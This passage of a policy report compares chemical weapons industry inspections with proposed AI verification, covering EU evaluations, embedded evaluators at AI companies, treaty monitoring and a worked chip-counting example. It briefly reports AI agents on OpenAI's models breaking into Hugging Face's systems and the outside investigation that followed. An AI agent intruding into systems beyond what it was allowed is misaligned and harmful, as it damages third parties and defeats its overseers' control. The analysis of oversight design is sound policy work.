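The leader's debriefing is a partial safeguard, because supervisors can ask why the team did not go in. But supervisors can change the text only within limits. The British guide tells companies that the final report should be consistent with the preliminary findings, and the host compares the two. If the team accepted a mild description on site, a much harsher one two weeks later would look like bad faith. Inspectors therefore need to put the facts in the preliminary findings, even if they choose the mark later.

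The list of buildings that the team entered is harder for a host to soften. Anyone can compare it with the description of the site and see how much the team did not enter, even if there was no dispute. This is useful on a 24-hour visit, when inspectors may choose three buildings out of thirty and enter all three without difficulty.

However, only a few people can make that comparison, because the report is confidential. In Britain the company also has to agree to the security classification of the preliminary findings. Chemical companies would probably share much less if other governments, or their competitors, could read the results. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the OPCW marks similar cases consistently.

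Confidentiality also complicates the British guide's warning that an uncertainty suggests to all member states that the host is not complying with the treaty. Other states would normally learn of the problem only from the Director-General's message to the Executive Council, or informally. The host's reputation is therefore most at risk if it fails to clear up the uncertainty, which gives it a strong reason to do so early.

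The same threat may make inspectors reluctant to use the mark. None of the three marks fits a matter that the team could only partly check but has no particular reason to worry about. For example, an inspector might look into the laboratory from the doorway for five minutes and see ordinary equipment. The team would have to either record an uncertainty, which would suggest a concern about the host, or leave the matter unmarked. Many team leaders would probably leave it unmarked and describe the limited view in the text, where readers could easily overlook it.

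## What the inspections of recent years recorded

Inspection reports are confidential, but the OPCW publishes yearly counts of industry inspections with issues requiring further attention (IRFAs). It recorded IRFAs at 23 of 241 inspections in 2017 and 13 of 241 in 2018. After the pandemic, it recorded them at 10 of 196 inspections in 2023 and 11 of 200 in 2024.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
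| Schedule 1 inspections | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 inspections | 42 | 42 | 49 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 inspections | 19 | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| OCPF inspections | 169 | 169 | 128 | 137 |
| All industry inspections | 241 | 241 | 196 | 200 |
| Inspections with an IRFA | 23 (9.5%) | 13 (5.4%) | 10 (5.1%) | 11 (5.5%) |
| "Gather further information" | 152 observations | 180 inspections (75%) | 116 inspections (59%) | 108 inspections (54%) |
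| Uncertainties | No figure | No figure | 0 | 0 |
| All inspection aims met | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

For 2023 and 2024, the OPCW describes the mildest mark as a recommendation to provide further information in declarations, which is presumably the same mark under another name.

### What it means to meet every aim

The OPCW reports that it met every aim in 2017 and 2018, but it also recorded issues requiring further attention (IRFAs) at 36 industry inspections in those two years. An aim can therefore count as met even when the declaration turns out to be wrong. For example, inspectors who have to check whether a declaration matches the site meet that aim even if they find that it doesn't.

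By definition, the claim also implies no uncertainties in those years. For 2023 and 2024, the OPCW states directly that it recorded no uncertainties, but its account of the industry inspections omits the sentence about aims.

The claim is harder to interpret for the aim of verifying that a site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Three inspectors with nine working hours cannot search every building at a large OCPF. If the OPCW counts this aim as met at all 169 OCPFs it inspected in 2018, it presumably means that inspectors had adequate access and saw no sign of such chemicals where they looked. That is a much weaker result than confirming a production range against a year of records, but both count as an aim met.

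These four years include 878 of the roughly 4,760 industry inspections that the OPCW carried out between 1997 and the end of 2024. Some of the others may have missed an aim or ended with an uncertainty. The British guide calls uncertainties very rare, which suggests there have been some.

### Most visits find a mistake

Inspectors often found problems with paperwork. In 2018, they found something to correct at about three-quarters of the sites they visited. The proportion fell to 59 per cent in 2023 and 54 per cent in 2024. The figure for 2017 isn't comparable because it counts observations, and one inspection can produce several, so at most 152 inspections (63 per cent) produced any that year.

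An inspection can receive both of the milder marks, so the number with no mark is uncertain. In 2018, between 48 and 61 of 241 inspections (20 to 25 per cent) had no mark. In 2024, between 81 and 92 of 200 (41 to 46 per cent) had none.

Some declarations are so inaccurate that the OPCW inspects a site it had no reason to visit. From 2010 to 2018, this happened in 65 of 2,069 industry inspections, or about 3 per cent. In 2017 there were nine such visits, two to supposed Schedule 2 sites and seven to supposed OCPFs. There were two in 2023 and three in 2024, all to supposed OCPFs.

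Late declarations contribute to this, since the OPCW may have to choose sites using old information. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities met the treaty's deadline.

These visits waste time but do no other harm. A company's failure to declare a plant site is more serious. The OPCW cannot select an undeclared site for a routine inspection, so the error never appears in these figures. Inspectors can find an undeclared plant only if it is on a site they are visiting anyway.

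### Why Schedule 2 sites receive more IRFAs

The OPCW's summaries for 2017 and 2018 divide the IRFAs by type of site. The table's last column adjusts for inspection size, using the inspector-days the OPCW reported for those years.

| | Inspections with an IRFA, 2017 | Inspections with an IRFA, 2018 | Rate over both years | Per 1,000 inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 9% | 4.6 |
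| Schedule 2 | 11 of 42 | 9 of 42 | 24% | 10.7 |
| Schedule 3 | 3 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 8% | 8.4 |
| OCPF | 8 of 169 | 3 of 169 | 3% | 3.1 |
| All | 23 of 241 | 13 of 241 | 7% | 5.8 |

A Schedule 2 inspection was about seven times as likely as an OCPF inspection to result in an IRFA. The gap is large in both years, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

One obvious possibility is that inspectors find more because they have more time and firmer rights of access. But Schedule 2 visits also produced more than three times as many IRFAs per inspector-day. If discoveries rise in proportion to the effort, the longer visits explain only part of the gap. (They may not, of course. The last day of a long visit might be when the inspectors finally compare the sales records with the production logs.)

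Schedule 2 declarations also leave more room for error because they give exact totals. An OCPF declares a broad production range, which it can get right even with poor records.

The difference could also come partly from how errors are marked, because an inaccurate production figure can count as a minor error at an OCPF but lead to an IRFA at a Schedule 2 site. Equally careless companies could therefore receive different marks.

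Schedule 3 sites might help separate these explanations, because their visits are as short as those to OCPFs but include a mass balance. Their rate per inspector-day is close to that of Schedule 2 sites, which suggests that the level of detail matters, but this rate comes from just three inspections, all in 2017. Schedule 1 facilities have no time limit but received fewer IRFAs per visit than Schedule 2 sites, which counts against time as the main cause. That comparison rests on only two inspections with an IRFA.

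Schedule 2 sites did not do better than OCPFs, although they have had more practice. By the end of 2018, the OPCW had carried out 868 inspections at 403 Schedule 2 sites, about two each, compared with 2,144 at 1,895 OCPFs, about one each. Earlier teams should have caught many of the standing errors at Schedule 2 sites, so either new mistakes replace them or practice does not help much with this kind of mistake.

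### Fewer IRFAs after 2017

The number of IRFAs fell from 23 in 2017 to 13 in 2018, although the OPCW inspected the same number of sites of each kind in both years. This could easily be chance. If each of the 36 inspections with an IRFA had been equally likely to take place in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 per cent of the time.

The rates for 2023 and 2024 look similar to the rate for 2018, but the mix of sites had changed. In its draft report on 2022, the OPCW (2023) counted 49 inspections at Schedule 2 sites, up from 42 in 2018, and 94 at OCPFs, down from 169. By 2024, OCPF inspections had risen to 137, still well below the 2018 level. Since Schedule 2 inspections produce the most IRFAs, this shift should have raised the overall rate.

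If each kind of site had kept its combined 2017 and 2018 rate, about 34 inspections in 2023 and 2024 would have had an IRFA. At the 2018 rates alone, about 26 would have. The actual total was 21. The numbers are small, but they point to a real decline in the rate since 2017, as does the falling share of inspections with the mildest mark.

Companies and governments may have become better at filling in declarations. The OPCW trains officials, and in January 2022 it released a revised handbook on how to declare.

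A less comforting possibility is that inspectors are finding less because their teams are smaller. In a review of the treaty's operation for the member states' 2023 review conference, the OPCW (2023) reported that two-inspector teams now carry out the vast majority of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections. On the earlier timetable, a team of two has 18 inspector-hours at an OCPF instead of 27. A smaller team can visit fewer buildings, though it may still be enough to check the paperwork, especially with the standardised briefings and new electronic tools that the OPCW introduced over the same period.

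The OPCW also issued new report templates during those years, and its internal practices determine whether an error is treated as minor or recorded as an IRFA. If those practices changed, the counts could fall without any change at the sites.

### A clean record with two explanations

The OPCW's accounts of these 878 industry inspections mention no deliberate breach of the treaty. One explanation is that the sites were complying and good escorts settled most questions before they reached the report. The other is that a typical inspection is easy to pass and would usually miss a carefully hidden breach.

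The record alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the number of breaches found depends on both how common breaches are and how often inspectors detect them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each inspection is an independent draw from all declared sites.

| Sites hiding a breach | Chance that an inspection uncovers it | Chance of no discovery in 878 inspections |
|---|---|---|
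| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.04% |

In the first row, breaches are extremely rare and inspectors are good at finding them. In the second, breaches are ten times as common but inspectors miss nine out of ten, so a clean record is about as likely as in the first. A clean record rules out only the third combination, in which breaches are fairly common and inspectors usually find them.

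The calculation assumes that none of the 57 inspections with an IRFA uncovered a deliberate breach. That is probably right, but the OPCW doesn't describe the IRFAs individually. Under its procedure for undeclared Schedule 1 production, for example, it would record at least some cases as IRFAs, and a reader of the yearly totals couldn't tell them from inaccurate production figures.

### The case for trusting the record

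Most of these sites are ordinary businesses that have no use for a nerve agent and a great deal to lose from making one, so a low rate of breaches would not be surprising even if nobody inspected the sites.

The many small errors noted in the reports are also reassuring about the inspectors. If escorts routinely talked teams out of recording problems, it would be odd for more than half of the reports to contain a correction. Escorts might object more strongly to serious findings than to a corrected address, but inspectors still recorded IRFAs at almost a quarter of Schedule 2 visits in 2017 and 2018. They evidently read the records closely enough to find substantial errors in declarations.

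Inspections may also prevent breaches that they would not detect. A government that wanted to make chemical weapons would have reason to avoid a declared plant, where inspectors might arrive with a few days' notice and ask about an unusual ventilation system. It would have to build or convert a site elsewhere, at greater cost and with more risk that another country's intelligence service would notice. None of this would appear in the OPCW's counts, so it is hard to say how large the effect is.

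Britain received six routine inspections in 2023. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* calls verification "a confidence-building measure" that helps states demonstrate that they are meeting their obligations. A state can do this by opening its sites and answering questions, even if the inspections are not thorough enough to catch a determined cheat.

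### The case that inspections would miss a hidden breach

Inspectors' success at finding honest mistakes does not show that they would find a deliberate breach. A company that has misread the declaration rules usually keeps accurate production records and gives them to inspectors, whereas one that secretly makes a nerve agent would keep that work out of its records and away from the buildings it expects them to visit.

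Chemical samples could help because they don't depend on the company's account of itself, but the OPCW has taken very few. It sampled at 11 industry inspections in 2015 and 6 in 2019. During the pandemic it almost stopped. From 2020 to 2023, it sampled at only 2 of 518 industry inspections, one in 2020 and one in 2023.

In its 2023 review, the OPCW expected to return to routine sampling that year. It carried out one sampling inspection in 2023 and six in 2024. Inspection teams recorded no uncertainties in 2023, which shows that they were satisfied with records, interviews and what they could see. Because only one inspection that year included sampling, we can infer almost nothing from this about what a laboratory might have found.

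A second concern is that each inspection covers only one site. Inspectors can check that a plant's sales match its invoices, but they do not normally follow the chemical to its buyer. The OPCW compares declared trade separately, and the results are much worse than those of the inspections. It found discrepancies in 567 (70 per cent) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023 that were large enough to declare. The figure for 2022 was 71 per cent.

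These discrepancies are weak evidence of diversion, since late national figures, simple errors or different ways of counting can also cause them. They do show that a state's inspections can record no uncertainties while its trade figures disagree with those of its partners. Chemicals accounted for in a company's books may not be accounted for after export.

The OPCW also inspects chemical sites unevenly across regions. In 2018, Asia had 58 per cent of the inspectable sites but received 42 per cent of the inspections, while the group of Western European and other countries had 32 per cent of the sites and received 39 per cent. The treaty's cap on yearly inspections in each country probably contributes to this, because it makes each site in a country with a very large industry less likely to be visited. The illustrative calculation above does not account for this unevenness, so it makes the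 clean record look somewhat more informative than it is.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has recommended changes to verification, and member states discussed how to respond in 2017. In 2023, the OPCW still listed the recommendations among the long-outstanding issues on which progress could make industry inspections more consistent across states.

### What more intrusive inspections found in Syria

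The OPCW's work in Syria gives some idea of how much a government can leave out of its declarations. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and a special OPCW team spent the following years trying to clarify what Syria had declared. By the end of 2024, according to the OPCW, Syria had amended its first declaration 20 times. The amendments added a weapons production facility, four research and development facilities, activities with six chemical warfare agents, and a substantial number of munitions. Nineteen of the 26 issues the team had raised were still unresolved.

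The OPCW also had a special mandate to inspect two sites of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, at Barzah and Jamrayah. It was supposed to visit each site twice a year, take samples, and have "full and unfettered access" to every building and room. During the third round, in November 2018, the team detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah. Syria had still not provided enough technical information to close the issue when inspectors returned for the eleventh round, six years later.

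The Barzah team had two things that an OCPF team usually lacks, a right to enter any room and a chemical analysis. It found something that still had no adequate explanation years later, but inspectors could not make the government explain it. The results of the Syrian inspections cannot be used to estimate how often a routine visit would miss something, because these were not routine industry inspections and Syria was under suspicion from the start.

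A better test of routine inspections would be to hide a mock violation at a cooperating plant and send in an ordinary team with the usual 24 hours, an escort and a company told to protect its secrets. Repeating this at several plants would give a rough detection rate to use in the calculation. In 2017 the OPCW held a similar field exercise in Britain, in which inspectors investigated a mock clandestine laboratory, a munitions store and a test area. But it was part of the OPCW's preparation for challenge inspections and emergency deployments rather than routine inspections, and the organisation's summary for that year does not report how much the inspectors found.

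## The limits that current proposals and laws set on AI facility visits

No treaty yet provides for international inspections of AI companies or data centres. Researchers have proposed ways to verify compliance if states agree to such a treaty. The European Union has given itself the power to examine AI models, and two American companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

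The treaty and the mandate specify what a chemical inspector should examine, when to leave, what happens if the host objects, and where to record unanswered questions. The AI proposals and laws describe in some detail what visitors may examine, but most contain little about time limits, objections or unanswered questions.

### Proposals, a law and two pledges

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's AI work. They consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run (the computation that produces a new model), and confirming that a test of a model is genuine. Many of the best technical solutions don't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as visits to data centres,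 can often make up for that.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, surveys a wider range of possible agreements. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in secret and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

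Two other proposals each describe a specific inspection regime. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new international organisation. Their ideas came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, for which they used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They found that inspectors who work for an international institution use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. Their organisation would therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use visits as a backstop.

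Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a narrower deal between the United States and China. Neither country could carry out a training run above a set amount of computing without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring. A secretariat governed jointly by the two countries would do the checking.

The EU's rules are already law. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office must first consult the AI Board, according to SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

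In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made a matching promise within days. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work.

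### What visitors may examine

The narrowest job proposed for inspectors is counting chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could do this at a data centre and install security cameras to make sure that declared chips don't leave. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing, so the visit should expose few of a company's secrets.

Finding out what the chips are used for is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors verify as much of the register as they can. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the data centre passes if:

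total chip-hours − verified chip-hours < chip-hours needed for a prohibited run

If this holds, too little unexplained computing remains for a violation. However, developers may be able to spread one training run over many data centres, perhaps with only 5,000 chips in each. Ten sites could then each pass the test while their unexplained chip-hours add up to a prohibited run. Someone would have to total the unexplained hours across all the sites, whereas chemical inspectors reconcile records one plant site at a time.

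Inspectors could check the register itself by re-running part of a declared job. Like a chemical sample, this would give them evidence that does not rest entirely on the company's word. They would have to do it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe also needs such a data centre, and special verification hardware in the data centres under inspection. Equipment would then do much of the checking, and human inspectors would see less.

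Daley would give his secretariat "narrowly specified" records of chip use and let it request managed access only when evidence suggests a breach. He worries that even harmless-looking records can reveal too much. A series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, power use and hiring data. He therefore wants the evidence of compliance to be separable from all other information, which he calls "filterability". The inspected side should also be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and disclosed. Escorts at chemical inspections similarly make sure that inspectors have erased their hard drives. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filterability is achievable against a hostile state.

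Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more specific about monitoring than about visits. Their network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any data that companies volunteer. They do not specify what inspectors could examine on site, and they list the access rules as work still to be done.

The Commission's powers are much broader. It can request a model's source code and its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). It can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, or for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Evaluators can receive every level of access employees have, and possibly more. The regulation doesn't mention entering a company's premises, though, so an evaluation might not involve a visit.

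The main restriction is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives two possible objectives, assessing whether a model meets its legal obligations and assessing whether it poses systemic risks. The Commission would struggle to justify asking for the weights if it were only checking whether a company had kept the right documents, but almost any part of the model could be relevant to an investigation of systemic risk. Chemical inspectors have similar latitude when they look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

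Anthropic limits its evaluators' access by listing what they may not see. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

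These three categories are probably easier to apply than an inspection mandate, because an employee only has to check a request against them, while a chemical escort has to judge whether a request serves one of the inspection's aims. But the exception for architecture could matter a great deal, because a model's design may affect how dangerous it is. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The company generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval.

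OpenAI has published less, but it said in September that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. In mid-October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### How long they may stay

Neither Andersson Sundén and colleagues nor Daley set a maximum length for a visit. Daley is more concerned with how early inspectors discover a prohibited run. If they discover it after someone has trained and copied the model, he writes, the regime has provided "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process.

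When the Commission requests access to a model, it must set a deadline for the company to provide it. The regulation doesn't require a date by which the evaluators must finish. A company that needs longer can ask for an extension before the deadline, with reasons, and the Commission decides. At a chemical plant, by contrast, an extension needs the host's agreement.

The regulation does set a time limit on fines, which the Commission must impose within five years of the conduct in question. Certain steps, including a request for access to a model, restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time when a case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

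METR's work gives some idea of how long evaluators need in practice. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with a fixed four-week assessment window. A later review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These periods cannot be compared directly with 24 hours at a chemical plant, since evaluators can do much of their analysis away from the company.

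A closer comparison is the investigation that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI in 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, longer than the limit for an OCPF but shorter than the limit for a Schedule 2 site. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

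If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts. This is good evidence that a short, rigid limit can undermine an investigation of a known incident. It is weaker evidence about routine visits, where nobody has to reconstruct what went wrong. The chemical weapons inspection rules would also have allowed more time with the host's agreement, which OpenAI gave.

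Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because they stay on site. An employee gains little by delaying an answer until the evening if the evaluator will be back the next morning. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

### Who can refuse a request

A company has little room to refuse the Commission. It has to provide the access the Commission requests and make sure that no technical or other constraints seriously impede the evaluation. Unlike the chemical rules, which allow written questions, the regulation has no procedure for objecting to an individual request during an evaluation. A company could presumably argue in court that a request went beyond what the evaluation needed.

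The company can object to experts the Commission appoints only on the ground that they fail the AI Act's criteria, such as independence. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the company's evidence proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails these criteria. States can reject OPCW inspectors much more easily, because they don't have to give a reason.

Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

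The Commission can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, where the integrity or confidentiality of an evaluation requires it. One likely reason is that a company that saw the test questions could adjust its model to them. In chemical inspections, by comparison, escorts may accompany inspectors throughout their visit.

The Commission can insist on all this because companies in the EU are subject to EU law. An international inspectorate would deal with governments, which have no equivalent authority above them, so it is more important for a treaty proposal to explain what happens when a host refuses. Neither Daley nor Andersson Sundén and colleagues include a rule for refusals.

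Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. This is consistent with the record of the chemical weapons treaty, under which no state appears ever to have requested one. Under their proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

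Such a system would have to cope with false alarms. If it checked 200 data centres once a month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 2,400 checks each year, it would cause 24 unnecessary inspections a year. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer unnecessary inspections but miss more violations. Even when an alarm was justified, the host could refuse to open the room that inspectors needed to see.

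Daley doubts that experts can settle how sensitive monitoring should be. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. He expects similar arguments over how large a secret training run monitoring must be able to detect under a treaty.

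The embedded evaluators depend on the companies' consent. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the evaluators work. These employees would resemble the escorts at chemical inspections, but they would have less reason to make sure the evaluators got their answer, because they would not share a government's need to settle open questions with the OPCW.

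Evaluators also have reasons to be cautious. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on OpenAI. Financial ties can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The EU regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

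Employees may also refuse to talk. OpenAI had fired three people by mid-October, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators. That would be a loss, because Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

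### What the record shows when a matter stays open

The closest equivalent to the OPCW's marks is the redaction statement that METR attaches to its reports. In the pilot exercise with four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was able to disclose the removal and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

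Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would have revealed commercial secrets and helped other companies speed up. He also said the review was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the review, but under the terms it announced for METR's embedded team, it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. The November review therefore shows how much a company may remove under loose rules, but not how the newer terms work.

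A redaction also differs from an OPCW "uncertainty" because the evaluators know the missing information and only the readers don't. If a company showed its evaluators nothing sensitive, its redaction statement could report no redactions. Readers would therefore also need a list of what the evaluators asked for and did not get, much as the chemical form lists the buildings that inspectors entered.

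Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and an evaluator's tier determines how freely it can publish. Infobae reports that organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need the company's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, also has the employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

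These terms followed a dispute. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from the redactions.

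The companies probably care so much about wording because evaluators' reports are meant for the public, so rival laboratories can read every detail too. Chemical inspection reports are not meant for the public, so the OPCW can keep a fuller record of a dispute.

The Commission's regulation also uses the term "preliminary findings", but these set out the case for a possible fine rather than what a team saw on a visit. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The regulation provides no standard form for reporting an evaluation and no mark for something that evaluators could not determine. However, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

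Daley wants any remaining uncertainty to be explicit. He suggests that a trusted panel should test monitoring methods and publish its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty. Those ranges would indicate how well a method works in general. Neither Daley nor Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose labels for questions left unanswered at a particular site.

### Which schemes draw on the chemical treaty

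Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and use the OPCW as an institutional model, especially for involving industry. They base their monitoring network on the 337-facility system of the organisation set up to verify the nuclear test ban. They also draw a warning about staffing from the OPCW, whose inspectors can stay for only seven years. AI inspectors would be even harder to keep, because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year.

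They argue that AI is harder to inspect because a data centre can train both medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. This understates how much the two problems have in common, since the equipment at OCPFs is versatile too. Visits to those sites are the closest chemical parallel to inspecting a data centre.

Daley doesn't mention the Convention, although he uses its term "managed access". His examples come mainly from nuclear arms control, and he uses biological weapons to show how hard it is to inspect technology that legitimate industry also needs. The Commission's regulation doesn't mention the Convention either. Anthropic uses bank supervision as its comparison. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a case where better verification made new agreements possible.

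The table leaves out the work of Harack and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart because it surveys methods for many possible agreements instead of proposing rules for one kind of visit.

| | What visitors may examine | Time limit | Who can refuse a request | How the report treats an open matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemical inspection | The declared plant and relevant records; other parts of the site under conditions | 96 hours at Schedule 2 sites, 24 at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | The state, usually through its escorts | As an IRFA or an uncertainty, with the host's comments |
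| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Not specified for visits | None given | No rule | No rule |
| Daley | Narrow records of chip use; managed access if evidence suggests a breach | None given | No rule | Uncertainty should be explicit; no set labels |
| European Commission | Whatever suits the evaluation's objectives, including code and weights | A deadline for the company to give access, but none for evaluators to finish | No procedure for refusing; the company can object to experts | No set labels |
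| Anthropic, for METR's embedded team | What an employee could see, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | A resident team instead of a timed visit | Anthropic, for the excluded categories | Anthropic can redact narrow categories; METR can comment on the redactions |
| OpenAI's pledge | For the company and assessor to agree before testing | Not announced by mid-October 2026 | Not announced by mid-October 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information; evaluators can disclose major redactions |

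## A fixed-time visit to an AI data centre, worked through

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare their AI chips and to report any training run of more than 10^26 calculations, and borrows its inspection rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors visit a data centre that has declared 100,000 chips. The treaty, the site and the visit are invented, and the results depend on these assumptions:

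- The operator keeps a register of every chip's serial number and location.
- The inspectors pick chips at random from the register and go to find them.
- They work in pairs and need two minutes for each chip.
- A chip "differs" if it is missing or if something else is in its place, and the inspectors always notice.
- The 24-hour limit applies, as at OCPFs, the closest chemical parallel. This leaves nine working hours if the team keeps to office hours. The 96-hour limit, with 36 working hours, is included for comparison.

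### Counting the chips

The chance that a random sample contains at least one chip that differs is:

1 − (1 − share that differs)^(number of chips checked)

If 1 per cent of the chips differ, which is 1,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Checking 300 chips takes one pair of inspectors ten hours, an hour more than they have. If only 0.1 per cent differ, the pair must check about 3,000 chips for the same chance, which takes 100 hours. The size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed, and a data centre with a million chips would also need about 300 to reveal a 1 per cent discrepancy.

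The time limit and team size therefore set the smallest discrepancy that a visit can reliably find. The figures in this table are for a team that spends all its working time counting.

| Team and working time | Chips checked | Smallest discrepancy found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, 9 hours | 270 | About 1,100 chips |
| Three pairs, 9 hours | 810 | About 370 chips |
| One pair, 36 hours | 1,080 | About 280 chips |
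| Three pairs, 36 hours | 3,240 | About 90 chips |

Whether 1,100 missing chips are too many depends on what someone could do with them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumes that an Nvidia H100 performs 10^15 calculations a second. At that speed, about 3,170 chips running constantly for a year would reach the treaty's threshold, and even one pair with nine hours would probably notice that many missing. If the threshold were ten times lower, 317 chips would be enough, and only the 36-hour visits would detect the loss with 95 per cent probability. With faster chips, fewer would be needed. A government could also reach the original threshold by taking 32 chips from each of a hundred sites, and a nine-hour visit to any one site would rarely reveal this.

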